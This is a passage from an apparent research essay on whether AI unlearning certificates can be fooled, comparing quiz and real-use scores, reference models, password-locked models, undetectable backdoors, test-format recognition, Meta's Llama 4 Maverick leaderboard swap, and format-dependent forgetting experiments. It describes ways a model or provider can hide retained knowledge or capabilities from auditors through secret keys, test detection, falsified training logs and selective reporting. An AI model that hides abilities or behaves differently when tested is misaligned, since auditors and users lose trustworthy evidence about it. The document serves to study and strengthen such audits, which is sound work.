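Ferrara's formula alone would give 32 points, since the altered model gets 74% of the answers wrong in the quiz and 42% wrong in use. That gap does not by itself show that the model has hidden knowledge. The reworded questions might simply be easier, perhaps because a longer sentence gives away more of the answer. If the reference model, which never had the knowledge, had scored 27% in the quiz and 55% in use, its own gap would be 28 points, and easier questions would account for all but 4 of the altered model's 32. In the actual example, the reference model gains just 1 point from the rewording, so difficulty cannot explain the other 31.

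The reference model also corrects for raw gaps that are too small. Suppose the ordinary questions were open-ended. The reference model could no longer guess from four options, so its score might fall from 27% to 5%, while the altered model's rises from 26% to 36%. The raw gap is only 10 points, but the excess gap is 10 − (−22) = 32 points.

The same 31 points can also be split as (58 − 28) − (26 − 27) = 30 + 1. Compared with a model without the knowledge, the altered model scores 30 points higher when questions are phrased ordinarily and 1 point lower in the quiz, so almost all of the 31 points come from knowledge that did not show up in the quiz.

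Robust cleanness gives the same result if the contract is sensible. With a κ_out of 10 points, the altered model fails because its score moves by 32, and the reference passes because its score moves by 1. Without a reference model, the auditor would have little basis for choosing 10. D'Argenio and colleagues anticipated comparisons with a reference, noting that a specification of correct behaviour can serve as one of the program versions being compared, although the manufacturer may be the only party who has one.

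The calculation assumes that rewording would change the score of a truly ignorant version of the altered model as much as it changes the reference's score. That could be wrong if the removal training damaged the model's ability to handle lettered options on every subject. The auditor can check for this by asking retain-set questions in both forms. With 500 questions in each form, and treating the four scores as independent, the 95% margin on the excess gap is about 8 points either way, so chance could plausibly explain an excess of 4 points but not one of 31.

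### Hard cases

The table gives invented scores for five other models, with the same reference scores of 27% and 28%.

| Model | Quiz | Ordinary phrasing | Excess gap | Defeat device under Ferrara's definition? | Robustly clean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared filter that refuses all questions on the topic | 0% | 0% | −1 | No | Yes |
| Knowledge equally suppressed everywhere | 26% | 26% | −1 | No | Yes |
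| Knowledge appears only with a secret key | 26% | 26% | −1 | No, if the key is rare | Depends on whether the key counts as a small change |
| Forgetting that did not generalise beyond the quiz | 26% | 50% | 23 | Disputed, probably yes | No |
| Knowledge returns after further training | 26% | 27% | 0 | No, unless such training is part of ordinary use | Yes |

Ferrara explicitly excludes the open filter, since the operator has declared it and it refuses in use just as it does in the test. But a filtered model still behaves differently from one that never learned the material. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) measured this on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors for which researchers can train a true reference model. The score runs from 0 to 1, and values below 0.05 conventionally mean that a statistical test can tell the altered model from the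 reference. A filter that recognised the topic and instructed the model to refuse scored 0.003 when it had to cover 1% of the authors and practically zero at 5%, because a model that never learned about an author makes something up instead of refusing.

The paper's own method uses the same detector but shifts the model's internal signals, leaving the weights unchanged. It scored 0.77 on the smaller set and 0.0014 on the larger. So on the smaller set, the test could not distinguish the model's answers from real ignorance, even though the model still held all the knowledge.

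A declared filter can also miss some questions. If it catches quiz questions on virology but misses the worried patient's question, the model will score higher on the removed knowledge in use than in testing. Under Ferrara's definition, this gap would be excusable only if the provider had declared that particular limitation, not just the filter's existence. Robust cleanness has no exception for declared behaviour. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) showed that simple instructions and filters can do very well on popular unlearning benchmarks, and recommended using them to check the benchmarks themselves. A high benchmark score therefore does not show that a provider has done more than install a filter.

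Uniform suppression meets neither definition, because the test accurately shows how the model behaves in use. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) argues that common removal methods suppress knowledge in roughly this way. It likens the scrambling of internal signals to a backdoor, a hidden reaction set off by a trigger. Here the trigger is the subject itself, so the suppression operates wherever the subject comes up. The provider's claim to have removed the knowledge may be false, but that would amount to mislabelling, and a better choice of questions would not expose it.

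#### Secret keys

A model with a secret key appears ignorant until someone enters a particular string of characters. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models to test how well evaluators can uncover hidden abilities. They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers otherwise.

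Their mechanism works the opposite way from Volkswagen's, which they mention as an example of hiding something from an auditor. With a defeat device, everyone except the auditor can access the model's knowledge, whereas with a secret key only the key holder can. The certificate of a model with a secret key is accurate for ordinary users, and the danger comes from whoever has the key.

The two mechanisms lie at opposite ends of a scale, and a model's position on it depends on how often ordinary inputs contain the key. Suppose the model scores 60% with the key and 26% without it. If one ordinary message in a thousand contains the key, the model's average score on ordinary messages is 0.034 points higher than its score without the key. If half of them do, because the "key" is something as common as a greeting, the difference is 17 points and the model effectively has a defeat device. Volkswagen's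 software was at that end of the scale because most trips eventually ended its test mode.

Ferrara's condition compares averages, so a rare key has little effect on the result unless Δ is set absurdly low. Robust cleanness applies to every input within the tube, so a single exception violates it, provided the contract treats the extra string as a small change. But the violation can be hard to prove. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can make it infeasible for anyone without the key to find even one input that reveals the difference. Making the test questions more natural, an obvious remedy for a defeat device, does not expose a well-made key.

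#### Forgetting that did not generalise

The most contentious case is a removal method that works on quiz questions because the provider trained it on quiz questions, and works badly elsewhere. Ferrara excludes what he calls incidental distribution shift, where a model performs worse on unfamiliar inputs and no property of the input controls the change, which could describe this case. But he includes models that score well on a benchmark because its questions leaked into their training data, even when nobody intended it. Those models do better on the inputs they trained on than on others, and the removal method does too, so it is more consistent to call it a defeat device.

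If the new phrasing merely makes the questions easier or harder, the reference model's score also moves and the excess gap stays near zero. An excess of 23 points means that the forgetting itself depends on the form of the question. A provider could reasonably resent the label, since Ferrara says that "defeat device" implies a violation and chose the term partly for that reason. Even so, the model contains a defeat device and the certificate should fail. Whether the provider did anything wrong is a separate question that depends on how the device got there. American law treated General Motors' air-conditioning settings in much the same way.

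#### Knowledge that returns with training

In the last case, neither the quiz nor a conversation brings out the knowledge, but a short period of further training does. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it performs well on typical inputs for the task, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A reasonable prompt must not itself supply the ability, so one containing a French–English dictionary would not count. They deliberately leave out abilities that only further training brings out, but note that anyone who has the weights, or permission to train the model, could exploit those too.

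Whether an unlearned model contains a defeat device depends on what counts as ordinary use. If the provider offers only a chat service, the test covers ordinary use and the model has no defeat device, although its knowledge may be only suppressed. If the provider publishes the weights, users will routinely train the model further, and a test that omits such training misses part of ordinary use. Even if the knowledge reappears after further training, it might have come from the new training data rather than the old weights. Greenblatt and colleagues could rule that out only because they had hidden the abilities themselves.

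### Recognising a test or reacting to its format

Volkswagen's software compared distances with stored curves, without any concept of a regulator, and the Fiat 500X relied mainly on a clock. By that standard, a model that fails to answer when a question has four lettered options has a sufficient discriminator. The same follows from Ferrara's definition, since π can be any measurable property. There is also a good practical argument for this standard. A hospital that relies on the certificate is equally misled whether the model understood that it was being tested or only reacted to the letter A, and an auditor can measure a reaction to format by asking each question in two formats.

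Yet someone chose those curves because they matched the official test. Without that choice, the response to speed and distance would have been an odd quirk of the engine. The English High Court's narrower reading of the emissions rules similarly requires an objective purpose connected with the test. If any reaction to format is enough, then every brittle model "recognises" tests, and the phrase no longer serves as a warning about models that might detect a new test as easily as the old one.

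Research on AI models shows how easily a test's format can be confused with its purpose. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals, can often tell test questions from ordinary requests, and several studies took this as a sign that models know when they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from purpose, using a probe trained in the usual way on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe labelled 98.8% of real benchmark questions as tests, but it also labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format, and it missed every test item in conversational form. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the rigid template.

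When she trained a second probe on all four combinations, the false alarms on rewritten requests fell to 7.2% and the probe caught all the conversational test items. This suggests that the model's internal signals carry some information about purpose as well as format. The evidence is thin, though, because all the conversational test items came from a single collection of dialogues, which the probe may have learned to recognise. A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

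In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore separate three things: whether a model's behaviour changes when a prompt looks like a test, whether its internal signals encode the difference, and whether those signals cause the change. Any of them can occur without the others. They also asked open models to judge directly whether a prompt came from a test, and measured how often each model ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, with 0.5 as chance. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.644 on the usual material to 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. The best model on those prompts scored 0.622. So in small open models, much of what looks like recognition is a reaction to format, but perhaps not all of it. The results provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

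An auditor can judge a certificate unsound once she knows that the model reacts to the format of the questions. To predict whether a better test would help, she also needs to know whether the model is reacting to the format alone or recognising that it is being tested, which she can find out by separating format from purpose, as Devbunova did. Suppose a student pastes a four-option virology question from her homework into a chatbot, and an auditor asks about the same fact in a casual message. A model that reacts to format will fail to answer the student but will answer the auditor, so rewording the quiz will expose it. A model that recognises tests will answer the student but not the auditor, however she phrases the question, as long as something other than the wording reveals that she is testing it.

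## Defeat devices built on purpose

Volkswagen's cars could recognise a test because people deliberately designed them to. A provider of AI models could do something similar, and some research on verifying removal assumes that it will. Under that assumption, the auditor must treat everything the provider says or hands over as possibly false. An auditor cannot know in advance which providers are honest, so she needs a test that would also work on dishonest ones.

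### What the provider controls

Xue and colleagues include the data owner, who asks for the removal, as well as the provider and the auditor. The provider holds nearly everything the auditor would want to examine, including the training data, the weights, the training records and the servers that answer questions. The auditor of a commercial service can often only send questions and read the answers.

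Xue and colleagues call such answers behavioural evidence. An auditor can collect it easily and without the provider's help, but it carries no mathematical guarantee, and a provider can pass some behavioural checks without removing anything. Parametric evidence, which comes from the weights or the training process, can support much firmer conclusions, but the auditor needs the cooperation of the provider she is checking to get it.

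A scheme called proof of unlearning has exactly this problem. The provider retrains the model without the forget set and logs every step *t*: the resulting weights w_t, the batch of training data d_t and the rule g_t for updating the weights. The auditor repeats steps from the log and checks two conditions:

‖w_t − g_t(w_{t−1}, d_t)‖ ≤ ε and d_t ∩ D_f = ∅

The first condition is that the recorded step produces the recorded weights, to within a small error ε. The second is that the batch contains nothing from the forget set D_f. If the log is genuine, meeting both conditions is far better evidence than a low quiz score. But the provider wrote the log, and Xue and colleagues report that a provider can falsify entries without retraining the model and still pass.

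Researchers have tried to make such records harder to falsify. One proposal is to run the training in a protected area of the processor. Another is to have the provider produce a short cryptographic proof that the computation followed the agreed steps. The cryptographic approach has worked for simple statistical models and for neural networks, but Xue and colleagues consider the amount of computation both approaches require a major obstacle to practical use.

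Data owners can also prepare their own evidence. A novelist might publish her text with a statistical watermark that only her private key can detect. The answers of a model trained on the text contain traces of the watermark, which should disappear once the provider has removed the text. One advantage is that the provider does not have the key. However, the novelist must mark the text before the provider collects it, so the method cannot help with data already in a model. No one could realistically mark the thousands of harmless texts from which a model learns virology, either.

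A provider could report selectively without falsifying anything. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one verification criterion and failed another, so a provider could run both checks and report only the one the model passed.

### Where the behaviour could sit

Test-dependent behaviour could sit in the weights, as it does in the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built. Every copy of the model then has it, and an auditor who obtains the weights is at least examining the part that contains it. The behaviour could also sit in the service around the model, in the filters that screen questions and answers or in the routing that assigns each request to a model. An auditor who examined only the weights would miss it, but she might notice it by repeating her test questions from an ordinary customer's account.

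The provider could also give the auditor one model and sell another. Neither model would behave differently when tested, so the auditor could study hers without finding anything wrong. Researchers could find Volkswagen's device in ordinary firmware because it was in the cars that people drove. With two separate models, neither contains a device, and the auditor would have to compare the model she tested with the one on sale.

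### Llama 4 Maverick

Something close to this happened with Llama 4 Maverick, which briefly came second on LMArena in April 2025. Visitors to LMArena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta released Maverick on 5 April with weights that anyone could download. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed best-in-class performance for the cost and cited an LMArena score of 1417, but that score belonged to "an experimental chat version" that people could not download.

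Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out the difference two days after the release. He called the advertised results "fake", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. LMArena then issued a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April. It said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, promised to rank the downloadable version and said it was updating its policies.

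The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the comparisons showed the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena corrected for such stylistic features, the model fell from second place to fifth. A user's post of 11 April, quoted in Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put the downloadable version in 32nd place, and several older models from other companies ranked above it.

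A Meta spokesperson described the ranked model as a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena", according to AINews. The spokesperson added that Meta had now released its open version and would see how developers customised it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of Meta's generative AI group, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained its models on test questions, VentureBeat reports. He said the uneven quality users had noticed came from software that outside services had not yet set up properly. In these replies, neither explained why Meta advertised Maverick with a different model's score. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly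 don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Ferrara classifies the case as an engineered defeat device because questions from LMArena went to a different model from the public one. The gap is the easiest of his conditions to establish, since one version came second and the other 32nd in the same contest. The discriminator is harder to establish, because his formula describes a single model M whose output depends on some property of the input, and neither version of Maverick had to detect anything. The condition is met only if M stands for the whole product that Meta called Llama 4 Maverick and the property is the website a question came from.

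Whether Meta concealed the swap is also open to dispute. The model's full name on LMArena ended in "Experimental", and Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that Meta did not point out that the results did not apply to the free model. The leaderboard policy that LMSYS (2024) had published a year earlier reserved the public ranking for models that outsiders could use as open weights, through an API or as a service. A careful reader could have worked out from the announcement that there were two versions. But Ferrara's definition requires the operator to declare what triggers the change, and a label as vague as "Experimental" hardly declares that.

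The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a provider that wants a model ranked before its public release must confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be evaluated again.

### Whether cheating would pay

Meta stood to gain publicity from a popularity ranking. The argument that providers would also cheat on removal certificates assumes that real removal is expensive, a certificate is valuable, and an auditor is unlikely to discover a fake. Let *c* be the cost of real removal, *V* the value of the certificate, *p* the probability of discovery, and *L* the provider's loss from being caught. Ignoring the cost of building the device, honest removal is worth *V* − *c* to the provider, cheating is worth *V* − *pL*, and going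 without a certificate is worth nothing. Cheating is therefore the most profitable choice when *pL* is smaller than both *c* and *V*.

Suppose that the certificate is worth $10 million, removing the knowledge costs $4 million and being caught cheating would cost $50 million. With these invented figures, cheating pays better than removal only if the probability of being caught is below 8%.

Removal can take a lot of computing power or cause a model to lose other abilities, but a provider can prepare for it. Xue and colleagues describe designs that divide the training data into separate parts and train a sub-model on each. With twenty equal parts, removing a novel that appears in only one of them means retraining one sub-model, which takes roughly a twentieth of the computing power needed to retrain them all. This would not work for hazardous knowledge, which is likely to be spread over all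 twenty. If the certificate permits filters, the provider also has the easy and honest option of declaring one. The temptation to cheat is greatest when the certificate requires removal from the weights.

The value of a certificate to a provider is mostly a guess, because no regulator is known to issue one. Meta's use of its LMArena score suggests that companies care about a good result from an outside body even when it has no legal force. A certificate is worth something only as long as customers believe it, so cheating across the industry would make it worthless, but a single provider can cheat and still benefit from the honesty of the others.

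The weakest premise is that discovery is unlikely. Outsiders noticed the two versions of Maverick within days, and anyone who worked on a device could reveal it. But Meta had made the comparison easy by publishing the weights and calling the ranked version experimental. A company that sells access to a closed model gives outsiders much less to examine. Volkswagen sold cars with its device in the United States for roughly six years before the EPA's notice.

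Even a low chance of discovery also adds up over time. A 3% chance each year becomes about 14% over five years (1 − 0.97⁵), well above the 8% at which cheating stops being profitable in the example. But companies usually replace AI models much sooner than drivers replace cars, which leaves less time to discover the cheating. The argument is therefore most convincing for a closed model that will soon be replaced, under a strict certificate with modest penalties. Even then, it shows only that a provider would have a motive to cheat, not that any provider has done so.

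### Degrees of fault

Suppose three providers' models all score 26% on a virology quiz but answer about half of the same questions correctly when customers ask in conversation. All three certificates are equally misleading, but some of the providers are more to blame than others.

The first company has installed a filter that blocks virology answers only for the auditor's account. Someone had to find out which account was hers and write a rule for it, and the rule has no obvious use except to mislead her. Under the English High Court's approach to emissions, a court could probably infer the filter's purpose from how it works. The filter could also be innocent, if the company is introducing it for all customers in stages and the auditor happens to be in the first group. Her results would look the same in either case. The company's release schedule could show which explanation is right, but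 the company controls that document too.

At the second provider, an engineer finds leaked certification questions and adds them to the forget set. He intends to lower the score, and he may believe that a model unable to answer these questions no longer knows the subject. He need not want the auditor to be wrong, but he should realise that her test no longer measures what she thinks it does. If the questions had been included unnoticed in a large collection of web pages about viruses, nobody would have intended to use them to lower the score. Ferrara labels the training of models on leaked benchmark questions "engineered (incidental)". The label is awkward because somebody ran the training but may not have chosen its effect on the test.

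The third provider tries one removal method after another and submits the first version that passes. Its engineers want to pass, as any honest applicant does, and may not suspect that anything is wrong. But if each inadequate version independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The provider would be more clearly at fault if it left out the failures when the auditor asked how many versions it had tested.

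Of the three, then, only the provider with the filter must have intended to deceive the auditor.

AI companies already test several versions in this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of LMArena that Willison quotes, objected that some providers were privately testing several variants of a model. LMArena replied in *Our Response* that any provider may do this, subject to capacity, and that the advantage is small. It estimated the gain at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

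New votes correct for luck, and new quiz questions would do the same for a removal test. But they would not help if the version that passed had kept the knowledge and really become worse at four-option questions. That version would fail the new questions too, and its low score would wrongly seem to confirm that the removal had worked.

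## Forgetting that holds only in the form of the test

A model can fail a quiz on facts it still holds even if nobody installed a filter, trained on leaked questions or meant to mislead anyone. This can happen just because the developer removes the facts with one kind of question and checks the result with the same kind. The model may then show format-dependent forgetting, in which it fails questions in the forms the developer trained or tested on but can still answer in other forms. Several research groups have measured this since 2025 by removing facts in one form and asking for them in another.

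### How training can miss the fact

A developer who has to remove Anna Berg's address might train the model on a dozen questions such as "Where does Anna Berg live?", adjusting the weights until the street becomes an improbable answer. Several different adjustments would achieve this. The model could lose the link between the woman and the street. It could lose only the link between the words "Anna Berg" and the street, and still give the address when asked about "the dentist who chairs the rowing club". Or it could start answering "I don't know" to any short question about where somebody lives. All three make the street less probable as an answer to the training questions. Because the training data contained no delivery labels, the loss does not measure whether the model would still put her address on one.

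The retain set may even favour the narrow adjustments. Removing a fact everywhere the model uses it tends to disturb related facts, which raises the loss on the retain set more than a change tied to one name and one kind of question would. Training also usually stops once the measured score is low enough, even if the model would still reveal the fact when asked in other forms. This explanation is plausible but not established, though the experiments below mostly fit it.

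### Choosing the version with the best score

Developers usually train several versions, and how they choose among them can make this problem worse. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains 20 versions with different settings. In four of them, the training has weakened the model's knowledge of the facts, while in the other 16 it has only affected answers to four-option questions. The developer keeps the versions that score no more than 27% on a four-option quiz and still do well on the retain set.

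All four versions with weakened facts pass the quiz, but three are rejected because they have lost too much related knowledge. Of the other 16 versions, 12 meet both requirements. So 13 versions pass, but only one has really lost the facts. Real removals were 20% of the versions trained but only 8% of those that passed. New four-option questions would not change this, but a different form of question would. If only one of the 12 also did badly when asked in conversation, two candidates would remain instead of 13, and one of them would be the real removal.

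Researchers choose versions in much the same way. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tried several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for each of three removal methods and saved a version after every pass through the data. They discarded versions that still gave the person's name when asked directly, and versions whose general command of language had collapsed. From the rest, they picked the one that assigned the lowest probability to the right answers to direct questions. They did this to compare the methods fairly, and then tested the selected versions with indirect questions. A provider who stopped after the selection would have had a good score and no reason to test further.

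### Changing the type of question

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) introduces ORT, a benchmark that measures how far forgetting carries over from one type of question to another. It covers 200 famous people and uses four types of question: short-answer, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice, and short-answer questions that the model must answer letter by letter. The multiple-choice questions test the same knowledge as the fill-in-the-blank ones, and the letter-by-letter questions test the same knowledge as the ordinary short-answer ones. Spelling out the answer can make a difference because a model normally produces a word like "author" as a single token, and training that makes this token improbable may not affect the separate letters.

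They compared four common methods. Gradient ascent reverses training, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a variant that weakens once an answer has become much less probable than it was in the original model. Both used running text about the person, while the other two used questions with answers. Refusal training teaches the model to say "I don't know", and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer such a reply to its original answer. The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the right answer in Llama 3 8B, relative to the original model. The last row is the researchers' own method, ROCR, discussed below.

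| Method | Short answer | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| ROCR | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% |

Refusal training worked best on the short questions used in training and hardly at all on multiple choice, where the score fell by 6%. Removing the knowledge completely would lower that score by about 65%, from 71% to 25%, rather than 100%, because a model without the knowledge still gives each of the four options some probability.

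Even its success on short questions came mostly from the model learning to refuse them, whoever they were about. The probability of right answers about people the model was supposed to keep fell by 48%, nearly as much as the 58% for the people it was supposed to forget. The usual checks for general damage would have missed this because they are multiple-choice, and the damage was to answers the model writes itself. Scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two general multiple-choice benchmarks, hardly changed, while the score on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, dropped considerably.

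In these experiments, a multiple-choice certification test would have exposed the refusal-trained model, while a short-answer test might have passed it. Multiple choice is therefore not a bad format in itself, but a quiz like WMDP becomes misleading when the developer also used four-option questions to remove the knowledge or to choose which version to submit.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this more directly with claims from scientific papers, including retracted papers. For computer science, they took 170 claims from papers in a public collection of training text. They wrote multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank, and "assertion and reason" questions about each claim. In the last type, the model decides whether a given reason explains a given statement. They then split the questions into two forget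 sets that covered the same claims with different question types, trained on one set, and tested on both.

The researchers first tested OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training data, using the method that combines reversed training on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The share of exactly right answers fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used in this training, but only from 89% to 88% on the other set, which asked about the same claims differently. The researchers also put the options of ten multiple-choice questions into all 24 possible orders. Removal cut the model's accuracy across these variants from 95% to 48%, so the model had not simply learned to avoid a particular letter.

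Part of the 36-point fall may be due to the specific questions used in training rather than their type, because the two sets differed in both. Forgetting also sometimes spread beyond the trained set. When Paul and colleagues trained the same model on the second set instead, its score there fell by only 6 points, while its score on the untrained first set fell by 16. In a small trial with 50 open-ended questions, the model's loss on the right answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59, so the removal had some effect outside the quiz formats.

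In Llama 3 8B, NPO combined with a retain set did make forgetting carry over to questions outside the training set. On medical claims, the score fell from 72% to 27% on the trained questions and from 56% to 15% on the others. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 65% to 47%. And 15% is below chance, since most of the questions offer two to four possible answers, so a model that had merely lost the knowledge would have scored higher. Scores on the retain questions rose, probably because the training included them, so a provider who reported only the forget and retain scores would have appeared to have an excellent result.

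### Changing the words

Forgetting can also depend on wording, even when the type of question stays the same. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) propose counting a fact as forgotten only if the model gets every version of the question wrong. They had three small language models write nine paraphrases of each question. They also asked each version after three unrelated questions with correct answers, which encourages the model to answer instead of refusing. Another language model judged whether each reply was right.

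They applied this to Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, after removing knowledge of ten famous people at once. Across the removal methods, the measured remaining knowledge rose by 6 to 28 percentage points. With NPO, the model answered 24% of the short questions correctly when each was asked once, but 50% when a correct answer to any version of the question counted. The method that combines forget and retain losses, which Paul and colleagues also used, scored 0% by the usual single-question standard, a perfect result, but 22% by the strict one.

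These figures need a comparison, because any model does better with about 20 attempts than with one. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, also rose by 17.5 points, from 61% to 79%. Guessing can raise scores too. A model with no knowledge that guessed right 2% of the time would have a 33% chance of getting at least one answer right in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰). Repeated answers from one model are far from independent, so the true effect is smaller, but measuring it would require a reference model without the knowledge, scored in the same strict way. Singh and colleagues had no such model. They did recognize the problem, and their own test questions avoided yes-or-no answers and asked for specific dates, names and places, which are hard to guess.

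Strict scoring also measures something different from Ferrara's gap, which compares averages. If one wording in 20 gets the model to reveal Anna Berg's address, customers will rarely see it, and the gap will be small. But Berg complained that the model has her address, and one wording that reveals it is enough to show that.

### Changing the language

Translating a question changes its wording but not the fact it tests. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used translations of TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with the last two also in Roman letters. Bilingual reviewers found that 93% to 99% of the translated examples they checked kept their meaning. The researchers removed the facts in one language and tested in the others. A model passed if a statistical test could not distinguish it from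 a reference model without the facts (a result above 0.1).

After removal in English, Llama 3 8B passed in English (0.26), Italian (0.25), Spanish (0.20) and romanised Hindi (0.17), but failed in Hindi's own script (0.04). After removal in Hindi, it passed in Hindi (0.15) but failed in English (0.002) and much more clearly in Spanish and Italian. An English-only test would have certified the first model and a Hindi-only test the second, although an English speaker could perhaps still have got the facts from the second model.

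This test detects any difference from the reference model, so failing it does not prove that knowledge remains. In the same study, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's score for general usefulness to zero, and the model failed the test by an enormous margin. Damage could also explain some of the failures across languages. Removal in English lowered the model's usefulness in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, and removal in Hindi lowered its usefulness in English from 0.62 to 0.43. The result of 0.04 is also close to the threshold, whereas the original model scored below 10⁻¹⁶ in Hindi, so most of the forgetting did reach the other script. Lizzo and Heck's evidence that removal in one language can fail to meet the standard in another is stronger than their evidence that the facts remain readable there.

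### Leaving out the name

The experiments so far changed how the question looked or how the model had to answer. Maharjan and Liu changed how the question identifies its subject. They chose Elon Musk as the person to be forgotten and trained on 300 questions and answers that all used his name. The test questions described him without naming him. A question might say that the subject founded a company to dig tunnels, and the model had to pick which of four other descriptions fitted the same person. The wrong options described people of the same sex and roughly the same generation, because models could find the answer by elimination in earlier drafts of the benchmark.

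Such questions are usually harder for unaltered models too. The unaltered Qwen3 8B answered 62% of them correctly for well-known technology figures, and 74% when the name was put back. To allow for this, Maharjan and Liu kept only questions about Musk that the original model had answered correctly by working out who he was. The original model therefore scores 100% on these questions, while guessing would give about 25%. Some of its correct answers will have been luck, so any altered model is likely to score somewhat below 100% even if it forgot nothing.

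| Model and method | Musk: right answers | Musk: name appears in the reasoning | Other people: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, gradient ascent | 58% | 94% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B, gradient difference | 69% | 90% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B, NPO | 65% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 39% | 0% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 40% | 3% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 35% | 36% | 37% |

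Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in about nine cases out of ten the reasoning still contained Musk's name. It worked out who the description fitted and then looked for another fact about him. Llama became a worse model overall, which is why it appears in the first two columns to have forgotten Musk much more thoroughly than Qwen did. The last column shows that Llama also lost about half or more of its right answers about people it was supposed to remember, and its ability to predict ordinary text deteriorated badly. With NPO it did only slightly worse on Musk (35%) than on everyone else (37%), so there is little sign that it had forgotten him in particular.

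The same column also qualifies the result for Qwen. Qwen scored between 5 and 18 points lower on questions about Musk than on questions about other people, so the removal had a modest effect that was specific to Musk and extended to indirect questions.

The other half of the claim, that direct questions no longer worked, has weaker support than the contrast in the table suggests. For Qwen, the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer barely changed with two of the three methods, falling from 0.31 to 0.27 and 0.28. With NPO it fell to 0.11, but it fell just as steeply on facts the model was meant to keep. An earlier NPO version already had an overlap of 0.10 when the right answers were still almost as probable as at the start, so the drop probably reflects a change in how the model phrased its answers. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to the model, is better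 evidence. For the right answers about Musk it rose from 2.5 to between 70 and 2,531. It also rose for the facts to be kept, though much less. Direct recall did suffer, but the damage was less selective than a single forget score implies.

Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO experiment on Qwen with representative people from technology, tennis and film. For famous people, the name still appeared in the model's reasoning in at least 74% of cases. For obscure people it never appeared, yet the model still matched 60% to 90% of the descriptions correctly. It seems to have linked one fact to another without using the name. In those cases, an auditor who searched the reasoning for the forbidden name would have found nothing.

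### Removal meant to hold in every form

If the trouble is that training acts on the form, one answer is to act on something that all the forms share. Ye and colleagues do this with ROCR, which changes a model's internal signal for one person into the signal for another. They feed the model a few sentences about Stephen King and record the signal at the end of his name, *h_f*. They do the same for a replacement, such as Donald Trump, to get *h_t*. If one layer of the network normally responds to King's name with the output *v_f*, they edit its weights so that it responds with this instead:

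*v_r* = *v_f* + (*h_t* − *h_f*)

After the edit, the model answers questions about King as if they were about Trump. The edit takes seconds, and the researchers choose it to leave the layer's response to other material almost unchanged. On Llama 3, the probability of correct answers about other people fell by at most 8% in any of the four question types, much less than with the other methods.

ROCR reduced correct answers more than the other four methods in every column of the ORT table, but it is not form-independent by the measure its inventors introduced. Correct answers fell by 71% on short-answer questions and by 25% on multiple choice, where a model that knew nothing would show a fall of about 65%. The edit also starts from the person's name. ORT mainly varies how the model must answer, not how the question identifies the person, so it provides little evidence about questions that use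 descriptions of the person like those in ShadowBench.

Singh and colleagues take a different approach with a method called JensUn. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set, and to keep its original answers to the rest. For both purposes it measures the distance between two sets of token probabilities, *P* and *Q*, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

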